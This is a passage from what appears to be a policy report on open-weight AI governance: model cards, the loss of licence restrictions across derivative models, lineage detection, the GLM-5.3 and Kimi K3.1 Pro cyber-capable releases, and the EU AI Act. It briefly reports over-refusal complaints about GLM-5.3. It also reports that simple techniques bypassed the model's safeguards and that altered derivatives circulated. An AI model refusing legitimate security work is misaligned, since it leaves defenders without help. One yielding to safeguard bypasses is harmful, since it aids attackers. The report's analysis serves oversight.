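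Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese developer Z.AI, later proposed a more demanding framework. They call worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step for open-weight release. Casper and colleagues found no mention of such a test in the documentation for Z.AI's own 2025 model, GLM-4.5. The framework also covers other kinds of tampering, such as merging, compression and direct editing of the weights, and calls for new tests whenever the training data, the model's tools or the form of release changes materially. For models that reason at length before answering, developers would disclose in the model card whether safety monitoring covers the full reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk remains.

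Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* combines safety testing with staged release and support for defenders. When the company released Inkling in July 2026, it held back the weights of a smaller version until it had finished testing that version.

### Objections to disclosure

The most serious objection is that developers write their own cards and have an incentive to flatter their models. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's integrity. Chae and colleagues reply that selective disclosure is harder to sustain if the card, the use policy and the licence must all agree. This is a weak safeguard, because the same developer writes or chooses all three and can omit the same fact from each. Their other suggestions are more convincing: independent audits, checks by hosting platforms and community benchmarks.

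Open weights let anyone with suitable hardware repeat Harbor-Clinic's 400 test prompts and compare the results. It is much harder to check whether a closed model wrote three-quarters of Harbor-Clinic's training data. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests for whether two models were trained independently, but researchers have largely neglected cases in which one model learned from the outputs of another with a different design. Outsiders will therefore find it hardest to verify the heritage entries, which Chae and colleagues value more than benchmark scores.

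Some critics doubt that anybody would read the cards. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in 2011 that mandatory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people and still impose burdens. Chae and colleagues answer that those disclosures target ordinary consumers, whereas the readers of model cards have technical skills. Many people who modify models do have such skills, but a small firm that downloads a finished chatbot is less likely to.

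*What's documented in AI* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 cards, found that the cards had a moderate effect on downloads. But a fuller card can make a model easier to find through Hugging Face's search filters, so extra downloads do not prove that people read the safety section. There is not yet good evidence that better documentation reduces misuse. Chae and colleagues propose long-term studies to find out, but acknowledge that cause and effect would be hard to establish.

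Cost is a stronger objection for small developers. Large companies can pay for outside testers, while a hobbyist may have only one graphics card and little time. Chae and colleagues accept that too many questions can make the useful answers hard to find, and they favour voluntary standards that vary with risk. They also warn that weak self-regulation may lead to stricter laws. But their own template has more than a hundred tick boxes, and they strongly recommend that developers fill in everything except the benchmarks for every open-weight model they release.

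Tse and colleagues make a more practical proposal, which would require the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and only simplified evaluation for those well below the frontier. A hobbyist who merges two small models could then name both, disclose any synthetic training data and list what remains untested, all with little effort.

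## What happens to use restrictions as models are modified

A fine-tuned model keeps most of the original model's abilities, but its weights don't carry the original's licence terms. A use restriction reaches the next user only if whoever modified the model repeats it in the new release, as Gemma's terms require. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,142,823 public model repositories, collected from Hugging Face in October 2025, to find out how often restrictions stay visible.

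### How the researchers traced restrictions

Xu and colleagues first worked out which models came from which, using metadata, model cards and naming habits, such as the ending "GGUF" for models compressed to run on personal computers. They found 1,033,781 links between parent and child models. When they checked the method on 417 repositories against answers from GPT-5, it scored about 94% both for finding links and for avoiding false ones. But the method misses models whose modifiers conceal the parent. Those modifiers are probably also less likely to repeat the parent's terms, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

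A program then checked whether each repository still showed a use restriction. It read the repository's licence file. If there was no file but the repository named a well-known licence, the program read that licence's standard text instead, so a modifier could be counted as keeping a restriction just by naming a licence that contained one. The program gave points for words such as "surveillance" or "malware" near a phrase such as "must not", for mentions of an acceptable use policy, and for the names of licence families known to restrict use. One point was enough to count as a restriction.

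The researchers tested the program on 200 licence texts that a person and GPT-5 had labelled. Of the licences it flagged, 96% did restrict use, and it found 91% of the restrictive ones. Across Hugging Face, it identified 1,916 restricted models at the top of their family trees. Together, these had 133,812 descendants within ten hops.

### Half the restrictions vanish in 1.31 hops

The share of descendants with a visible restriction fell quickly with each generation. Xu and colleagues fitted a curve with a half-life of 1.31 hops:

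share retained after *h* hops = 0.5^(*h*/1.31)

After one hop, the exponent is 1/1.31, or about 0.76, and the formula gives 59%. It gives 35% after two hops and 20% after three. The curve fits the averages at each distance closely (R² = 0.98), though it cannot predict what any one modifier will do. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models lost their restrictions at different rates, but all three families lost most of them.

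A missing label does not prove that anyone has misused the model. The modifier may have forgotten it or used software that filled in only part of the card. A missing label also does not end any legal duty the original licence created. Xu and colleagues measured what the public can see, which they distinguish from what the law requires.

Some developers who modify a model replace its licence terms. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that the licence changed in 14.98% of 320,065 pairs of a parent model and a model derived from it. Models derived from those under Gemma, Llama and OpenRAIL terms tended to move to more permissive licences. When derivatives of Gemma-licensed models changed licence, for example, they most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT. Laufer and colleagues suspect that open-source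 norms influence developers more than the fear of a lawsuit does.

Documentation also shrinks as models are modified. On average, a child's model card was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards with phrases such as "automatically generated". *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that only 5.1% of parent-child pairs had identical tags, which include the licence, while 31.4% had identical sets of technical configuration keys. Modifiers have a practical reason to take care with the configuration, because a mistake can stop the model from running.

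### Whether anyone can tell which terms apply

Xu and colleagues also measured what they call the auditable proportion, the share of descendants for which public evidence is good enough to work out whether restrictions apply. A model doesn't count as auditable if it has no recognisable licence, if any of its ancestors lacks one, or if it merges parents with conflicting terms and there is too little evidence to settle the conflict.

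A model can therefore lose its restrictions and still be auditable. If a modifier releases a child of an OpenRAIL model under an MIT licence, for example, an auditor can see that the two licences conflict. But a model that repeats its parent's restrictions may not be auditable if a more distant ancestor has no licence.

Only 38% of models were auditable after one hop. The share rose above half at some distances between two and four hops, then fell to 26% at six and 9% at seven. The 38% figure is lower than the 59% retention figure for the first hop partly because the retention figure counts a model once for each restricted ancestor, while the auditable share counts every model once.

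The "governance horizon" in the study's title is the first distance at which no more than 20% of models are auditable, which is seven hops. With a cut-off of 40%, the horizon would be one hop. The figure for the first hop matters more in practice, because most descendants are only a few hops from their source. A regulator who could trace every lineage to six hops still could not determine the terms of 62% of the direct children.

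### Models with several parents

Merging creates a problem that fine-tuning does not, because the parent models may have different licences. Suppose a hobbyist averages the weights of two models, one under Llama's licence and the other under Apache 2.0. The result contains part of the Llama model, so the hobbyist should pass on Llama's restrictions, but the Apache label is simpler and more attractive to users.

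Xu and colleagues studied 3,304 cases of merges with at least one restricted parent. Modifiers gave the new model a permissive licence in 6.6% of cases where the parents' terms conflicted, against 4.5% where all the parents were restrictive. The gap remained at about two percentage points after the researchers matched similar cases, although they could not fully account for differences in the models' ages. The effect is small, and merges probably do more damage by spreading uncertainty, since one parent with no licence makes the terms of the merged model, and of everything built on it, unclear.

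### The comparison with Python packages

Xu and colleagues also asked whether licence terms fade in the same way on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public collection of Python software, where developers build on each other's work. They took packages under the GPL, which requires derivative works to keep the same terms, and scored the licences of packages that depended on them from 0 (permissive) to 1 (strictest).

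The average fell to 0.53 after one hop and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth. Unlike the figure for restrictions on models, it did not fall towards zero. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how links are recorded. A Python package lists the packages it needs in a machine-readable form, whereas a derivative model's link to its parent may appear only in an optional field or a sentence on its card.

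That explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it. The researchers left out packages with no identifiable licence, while missing licences were a major cause of the decline among models. They also measured how strict a package's licence was, and a developer may have chosen a strict licence for unrelated reasons. Software also did no better than models at the first step, losing nearly half of the original strictness. Still, the comparison gives some reason to think that machine-readable links would help in long lineages.

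### Rules that a platform could impose

Xu and colleagues then simulated three rules that Hugging Face could apply to models with no recognisable licence. Under the first, a model inherits the strictest terms among its ancestors. Under the second, it inherits terms only if its ancestors' terms agree. Under the third, compulsory declaration, every model covered must have definite terms. It inherits them where possible, and the platform treats it as restricted if there are none to inherit.

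The table gives the average governance horizon, in hops, over 500 simulated runs. Without any rule, it is seven.

| Share of unlabelled models covered | Inherit the strictest terms | Inherit if ancestors agree | Compulsory declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 8.4 | 19.8 |
| 100% | Over 30 | Over 30 | Over 30 |

Inheritance fails for a lineage in which nobody ever declared a licence, because there is none to pass down. If someone merges a model from such a lineage with a well-documented one, the uncertainty about licensing spreads to the new model and its descendants. Compulsory declaration does better because it also covers these lineages. Even so, results at 75% coverage vary widely, from eight hops to more than 30, with an average of 19.8.

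The simulation also counts a model as resolved once it has a definite label, even if the label is wrong. A platform that marked every undocumented model as restricted would create restrictions that some developers never intended. It could reduce this problem by asking uploaders first and applying the restricted label only if they do not answer, but that would still be a huge task on a site with more than two million models.

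### From models to applications

Most people use a model through an application, and the model's terms can also be lost when that application is licensed. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched for popular Hugging Face models in the code of applications on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software. In 35.5% of the links between models and applications that they could classify (128,568 of 362,424), the application's licence conflicted with the model's, nearly always because the application's licence was permissive and the model's was not. Only 0.4% of the links from models with AI-specific licences, such as OpenRAIL or Llama's, led to an application with the same kind of licence.

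The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how a conflict is defined. The rate was 3.2% under the European Commission's compatibility rules, which do not cover AI-specific restrictions. A developer can also legitimately put an MIT licence on their own code and include the model's terms separately, and an application that only downloads a model when it runs may not be distributing the model. The figure is therefore better evidence that users of these applications would not see the restrictions than that a third of the developers broke a licence.

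A later audit by much the same team, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. AI-specific licence terms carried over from model to application in 4.2% of cases. StarCoder, the code-writing model with an OpenRAIL licence, was used in 321 applications with a known licence, and 314 of them had dropped the OpenRAIL terms.

In 62.3% of the chains, at least one dataset, model or application had no declared licence. Many of these gaps came from a few famous datasets, such as ImageNet-1K, an image collection used to train 243 of the audited models. The top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence had been trained on data without one. Clarifying the rights in a few dozen or a few hundred datasets would therefore fill many of the gaps.

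### Permissive labels without the licence

Even the permissive licences MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD-3-Clause require people who redistribute a model to include the licence text and any copyright notices. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models labelled with one of these licences. They found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among the GitHub applications in the same supply chains, 74.2% had both.

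Large organisations did no better, as seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations had both documents. When a model did have both, only 5.75% of the links to applications preserved its copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the design of the two sites explains much of the difference. GitHub users expect to see a licence file, whereas Hugging Face users usually pick a licence label for the model card.

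Jewitt and colleagues warn that use without the required notices may fall outside the licence. A developer who chose Apache 2.0 seems unlikely to sue over a missing text file, especially if the developer left it out too. These omissions are more worrying for restrictive licences. Most people do not copy a standard text, even though doing so takes almost no effort and limits nobody's business, so they seem unlikely to pass on a long list of forbidden uses.

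### Machine-readable terms and signatures

Software could automate some of this work. The software-component standards SPDX and CycloneDX can already record a model's licence, parents and datasets in machine-readable form, but no tool fills in these records automatically for AI models. If one did, a platform could warn modifiers about a licence conflict before they published. In their 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype checker that found a compatible licence to resolve 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications.

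A checker of this kind requires a record of which models a given model was derived from. According to the permissive-washing audit, only 29.6% of Hugging Face models have a declared base model. Many of the rest were also derived from other models, though some were not.

Digital signatures instead help users check whether a file is genuine. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard method. A program calculates a hash, or short digital fingerprint, for every file in a release. The developer signs the list of hashes with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that nobody has altered the files. If the release includes the model card and the licence, the signature covers them too. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own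 models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), however, describes verification as still a manual step when servers download models.

A signed card proves who published it and that it has not changed since, but its contents may still be false. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the original signature does not cover any derivative. Whoever modifies the model can sign the new one, but that signature does not show which model the new one came from or what terms applied.

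This gap exists even for simple compression. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of GGUF models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to recreate the compressed file exactly and confirm that it came from the signed original. For four repositories that disclosed more than most, Liu and Tsai recreated seven of eight files exactly after supplying two technical settings that the model cards had omitted. The problem looks fixable, since a platform could ask for those settings at upload.

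### Working out a model's ancestry from the model itself

If a modifier will not name the parent model, it may be possible to identify it from the weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a child's weights remain much closer to its parent's than to those of an unrelated model. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that compares weights sampled from the same positions in each model. For a model of about 15 gigabytes, the tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes and takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer. In a test on models with well-documented origins, it identified the right parent in all 13 cases and matched none of the 107 wrong pairings.

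The tool can also estimate the proportions in which a merged model combines its parents, because most merging methods come close to taking a weighted average of them. The creator of Monarch-7B had published its proportions as 36%, 34% and 30%, and the tool estimated 37%, 35% and 29%. However, it did not certify the model as a merge, because two of the parents were too similar. The tool also needs a list of possible parents.

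To decide whose licence applies, an auditor needs to know which of two models came first, but similarity alone does not show this. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by adding a third model from the same family. If the models are pictured as points on a map, two models derived from the same parent usually lie in quite different directions from it, while the parent and one child lie in more similar directions from the other child. In tests on 176 language models from 16 families, this pattern identified the right parent in 95.3% of cases. The test requires the models' weights and a known family, and the correct answers came from Hugging Face metadata, which may contain errors.

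Some derivatives are available only as an online service, with the weights hidden. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to infer a model's parent from the probabilities that models assign to given pieces of text. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to its training examples, and its children inherit part of this increase. The method identified the right parent 74% of the time in small family trees, where guessing would succeed about 17% of the time or less. But to do this well it needed the training examples, which few outside auditors would have for someone else's model, and it cannot handle merges.

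Methods that compare weights cannot detect distillation, because it copies no weights. Someone determined to hide a model's origin can also defeat some comparisons by rearranging the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore describe a match as statistically consistent with descent, not as proof of it. They knew of a disputed case from July 2025, when an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 on one measure between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's, the group's analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could rerun it.

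Scanning the 2.9 million models on Hugging Face at two minutes each would take a hundred computers about 40 days, so the cost of computing is not a serious obstacle to wider use. Deciding what to do with a probable match is harder, because a false accusation could hurt an honest modifier. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool names a parent model only when it estimates the probability at 90% or more. A platform could respond to a match by asking the uploader to confirm the parent and its terms, which would catch many honest omissions without accusing anyone.

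## Two releases of models with hacking ability: GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Licence terms and documentation often disappear as people modify a model, so a developer's best chance to limit harm comes before it publishes the weights. Two Chinese developers tried to do this in 2026. Z.ai, whose Chinese name is Zhipu, gave security partners access to GLM-5.3 two weeks before publishing the weights. Moonshot AI removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Both models were still good at hacking when released.

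### What GLM-5.3 can do

Many attacks on software start with a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider make a program misbehave. The attacker then writes an exploit, which uses the flaw to steal data or take control of the machine. Defenders also look for vulnerabilities so they can repair them, and they write exploits to check how serious each flaw is.

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further. Its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), reports that hacking ability grew "faster than we expected" during this training. Some of this growth was intended. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), the surprise was that training the model to find flaws also made it much better at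 exploiting them.

The table shows scores from the model card. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are closed models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding vulnerabilities | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a working exploit | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved out of 869, longer time limit | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

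GLM-5.3 was level with the closed models at finding vulnerabilities but well behind at exploiting them. The ExploitGym comparison is rough. Z.ai ran this test on only three models, all Chinese, so the closed models' results came from elsewhere, according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze. Z.ai also adjusted the time limits to account for how fast each model produces text.

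Government testers have partly confirmed these findings. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave Kimi K3 a score of 32% on ExploitBench, almost the same as Z.ai's figure. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September and found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

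### Two weeks of restricted access

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai widened access and offered the model through an API (a connection to its own servers), and finally it published the weights. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* adds that Z.ai at first reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for selected partners and verified users.

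Z.ai's testing partners included Tsinghua and Nankai universities, the security companies Qi An Xin and Venustech, and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Together they confirmed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS.

KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. All vetting ended with that release. Hugging Face lists the model as ungated, so people can download it without applying or identifying themselves. Z.ai had acknowledged in advance that it would be unable to control how people changed or used the model once the weights were out. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to stay registered while they use the companies' most capable hacking models.

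Z.ai's model card includes the hacking scores but no results from the two weeks of safety evaluation. It also omits what the partners tried and whether anyone tested the model by retraining it to cause harm, which Tse and colleagues call necessary.

GLM-5.3's size gave some protection against casual misuse. The model has 753 billion weights and, according to KIberblick, needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory to run. An ordinary home computer has far less, though people can rent machines with enough memory.

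### The GLM-5.3 licence

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence but wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3. The new licence follows MIT almost word for word, according to noze, and lets people use, change, fine-tune, share and sell the model. It adds one condition for companies that offer "Model as a Service", defined as letting outsiders run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data.

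Such a company "must pass Z.AI's security review" before it uses GLM-5.3 or a derivative commercially if it and its affiliates together take in more than $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. Brand and Lambert (2026) quote the clause in full in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how it works, but must do so reasonably. The condition does not apply to companies that build the model into particular features of a product, or that only pass requests to a model on someone else's servers.

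Amazon or Microsoft would therefore need a review before selling direct access to GLM-5.3, but a small hosting company or a criminal group on rented machines would not. The licence also doesn't forbid hacking or any other use, so it is looser in this respect than the Llama and Gemma terms. The review could still do some good if Z.ai used it to make the largest hosts monitor their customers, though someone who wanted to avoid the monitoring could go to a smaller host.

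The clause probably also has a commercial purpose. Brand and Lambert note that leading Chinese developers have tightened their licence terms just as Google and Meta have loosened theirs. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires anyone who runs a hosting or fine-tuning service to sign a commercial agreement, and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, requires one above a revenue threshold. These terms mostly burden companies that could compete with the developers' own paid services.

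The licence also does not define "affiliates", although the Chinese version uses a term that Chinese law defines. A subsidiary or part-owned company might not know whether it has to count its investors' revenue.

The condition does not cover GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 321 billion weights that Z.ai released under the ordinary MIT licence. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 times for the full model.

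### After the weights were public

Modifiers posted derivatives within days. By 2 September these included several compressed versions that need less memory, and one set of them had 74,544 downloads. Compression lets more people run a model, though it does not deliberately remove the model's refusals. Safeguards also became a problem. Hugging Face later removed one GLM-5.3 derivative, and a company sold access to an altered version.

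Attackers may not have needed an altered version of GLM-5.3. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques had bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards switched on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious users, but acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

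Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The comparison reflects more than the quality of Z.ai's safety training, since Anthropic can also screen requests on its own servers. But an attacker choosing between the two would care about the overall difference, whatever its cause. Other researchers can download GLM-5.3 and check its figures.

Some ordinary users complained instead that the model refused too much. On its Hugging Face discussion pages, one person wrote that it refused more requests than GLM-5.2, and another titled a post "Safety Maxxed to oblivion". A few posts are weak evidence, but they are compatible with Anthropic's results, because a model can refuse a security engineer's honest question and still comply with an attacker's request if the attacker knows a simple trick. Extra refusals of this kind inconvenience defenders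 more than they stop attackers.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing training material

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. The company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. The weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

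The model gained 48 percentage points over its predecessor without the material and would have gained 57.5 with it. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement on this test. That is a real sacrifice for a company that competes on ability, but the model it released to the public was still far better at hacking than the previous one.

Hacking ability is difficult to filter out because much of it is ordinary programming skill. As KrASIA points out about GLM-5.3, a model that can understand, debug and change complex code can use the same skills to find weaknesses in it. Knowledge about biological weapons is easier to separate from what most customers want. If Moonshot had tried to remove most of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, it would probably have made the model worse at writing software.

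Moonshot's approach has the advantage of continuing to work after release. Every copy of K3.1 Pro lacks what the missing material would have taught it, whereas Z.ai's restrictions on access to GLM-5.3 ended when it published the weights. But someone could fine-tune K3.1 Pro to teach it what it missed, and a model that already programs well needs less of this training than one that doesn't. The unmodified model's score does not show how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the lost 9.5 points.

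Moonshot's licences have done little to address misuse. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) quotes the modified MIT licence under which Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025. It required companies to display "Kimi K2" in any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. For K3, Moonshot introduced the commercial agreements for hosting and fine-tuning services. It can change the terms again with each version, so K3's licence is only a rough guide to K3.1 Pro's.

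### A framework for deciding what to release

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, an independent AI safety organisation, published the framework by Tse and colleagues. It covers only open-weight models whose abilities in risky fields approach or match those of frontier models. Developers would judge these models on four dimensions.

The deployment environment is where people will run the model and under what oversight. The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm, such as a hostile government, a careless user or the model's own faulty training. An enabling capability is an ability that makes a particular harm possible, such as writing exploits. Societal resilience is how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, which depends, for example, on how quickly companies repair their software.

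A model crosses the danger threshold when its environment, threats and abilities together exceed what society can absorb. An open-weight model crosses it at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer cannot filter requests or ban users. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to assess an open-weight model by what someone with ample resources could make it do after modifying it.

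The assessment places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Level of risk | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for "uncensored" and maliciously fine-tuned versions | Full publication of the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take precautions | Restricted or staged |
| Red | Unacceptable because the model crosses a red line, for example in cyberattacks or biological threats | Suspended or postponed until a new evaluation |

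If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the response has to come from hosting platforms, deployers and defenders.

Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement of the four dimensions and give no formula or numerical threshold for combining them. This is understandable because no one can measure societal resilience well, but it leaves a lot of discretion to a developer that wants to release its model. Two honest reviewers could also put the same model in different zones.

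Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but do not assign it to a zone. Full publication fits the green zone only if the model's risk is acceptable even without safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's assessment. A yellow rating would fit the staged release better. But after the last stage everyone has the weights, and the remaining risk is the same as if Z.ai had published them on the first day, unless defenders have used the time well or Z.ai has improved the model.

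### Stages and tiers

*Beyond the Binary*, by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes access tiers in which a model could stay permanently. Most models could remain open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer would let only credentialed researchers download it. This follows the practice of medical databases such as UK Biobank, which vet researchers and hold them to security standards. Other users could work with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can run experiments without receiving the weights.

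The researchers accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier. They want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests, so that one company does not publish a model that another would have withheld. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai leaves much of this judgement to developers.

Full publication of a model's weights ends every earlier restriction on access. Permanent tiers avoid this, but they depend on approved users keeping the weights secure. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in 2023, but unofficial copies soon spread. A sandbox makes such leaks less likely, though some research requires inspecting or changing the weights directly.

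Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* is closer to Z.ai's approach, since its stages also lead to publishing the weights. But Thinking Machines made the release of its smaller Inkling model depend on completing its tests. That is better than setting a date in advance, if the developer is willing to act on a bad result.

### What two weeks can achieve

One purpose of a delay is to let defenders repair software before attackers get the model. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it had publicly disclosed only 53 of the 2,436 vulnerabilities, according to a summary on baeke.info (2026). The other 2,383 were under embargo, which normally means the details stay secret while the software's makers prepare a fix. Some makers may have finished by 28 August, but two weeks is very little time to fix so many flaws in so many projects. From that date, anyone with the hardware could run GLM-5.3 on the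 same software and perhaps find the same flaws.

The gap between closed and open models gave defenders a longer head start. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3's weights came out more than four months later. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. A two-week delay adds only about a tenth to the current gap.

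A short delay before publishing a model's weights is not necessarily a safety measure. Moonshot promised the weights of Kimi K3 earlier in July 2026 and published them on 27 July, and it took 12 days to publish those of K3.1 Pro. Z.ai differs in the work it said it would do during the delay.

That work could also have helped Z.ai decide whether to publish the weights. Outside testers may find dangerous abilities or weak safeguards that the developer missed. But their findings matter only if they can change the outcome, and Z.ai had announced when it would release the weights before the two weeks of testing began. Z.ai may have fixed some faults during that time. Even so, Anthropic bypassed the released model's safeguards with simple techniques a month later, which suggests that the testers either did not try such techniques or did not persuade Z.ai to wait.

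A developer could make the process more credible by stating beforehand which results would postpone the release, and by publishing the results afterwards. It could also delay the release until the makers of the most important software had fixed the worst flaws. The developer would lose some sales and publicity by waiting. If a competitor released a similar model in the meantime, the delay would help defenders less, though the evidence from the tests would still be useful.

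### The case against restriction

Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders, arguing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It launched a programme in which a GLM model scans open-source projects for flaws if their maintainers ask. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 was the Chinese model that Hugging Face had used to investigate its break-in.

Restricting access also lets a company choose which defenders get help. The organisations that worked with Z.ai on GLM-5.3 were Chinese universities and security firms, while Anthropic selected the defenders who could use Mythos Preview. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program, or a hospital with two security staff, may be in neither group.

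*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that open weights are one of the few ways for many countries to avoid depending on foreign AI providers. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those have the specialised chips that AI needs, so many countries cannot train a frontier model. Gomes expects strict limits without a supervised alternative to push people towards informal channels and providers that regulators cannot see. He adds that restricting downloads would not stop people from fine-tuning away the safeguards of closed models.

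The point about dependence is convincing, but the evidence that restriction pushes people into covert use is less direct. Much of it comes from export controls on chips, including a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia hardware. A withheld model can't be smuggled unless someone leaks it. Gomes also concedes that subsidized, monitored access would keep more users under oversight. His argument is therefore stronger against permanent closure than against a delay of a few weeks or months.

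People also disagree about how dangerous these models are. On 17 August Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, warned that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, and DeepLearning.AI found reasons to doubt his warning. In a joint American and British test, Kimi K3 failed to run code of its own choosing, the most severe outcome, in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The most capable closed models, with safeguards off, did so in an average of 20 tasks.

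That result is reassuring about K3 but is weaker evidence about its successors. GLM-5.3 scored far higher than K3 on the same benchmark only weeks later. AISI, which took part in the joint test, still warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

A longer delay would harm defenders less if the developer let many more of them use the model on its servers in the meantime. Z.ai's scanning programme already gives maintainers some of the benefit without giving them the weights. Organisations that cannot send confidential code or records to another company would benefit less, and would have to wait to download the weights.

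## The EU AI Act: duties to document, monitor and report

Z.ai and Moonshot largely decided for themselves what to test and disclose before releasing their models. In the European Union, the AI Act makes some testing and disclosure compulsory. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its heaviest duties fall on developers of the largest models and on companies that use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring. Someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and posts the result may have no duties under the Act.

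### Models, systems and dates

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A system is a model plus whatever people need to use it, such as a chat window. The main duties belong to the "provider", which develops a model or system and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Offering a free download counts as putting it on the market if this is part of a commercial activity, even when the developer is outside the EU. If a developer uploads weights to a site like Hugging Face, the developer is the provider, not the site, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

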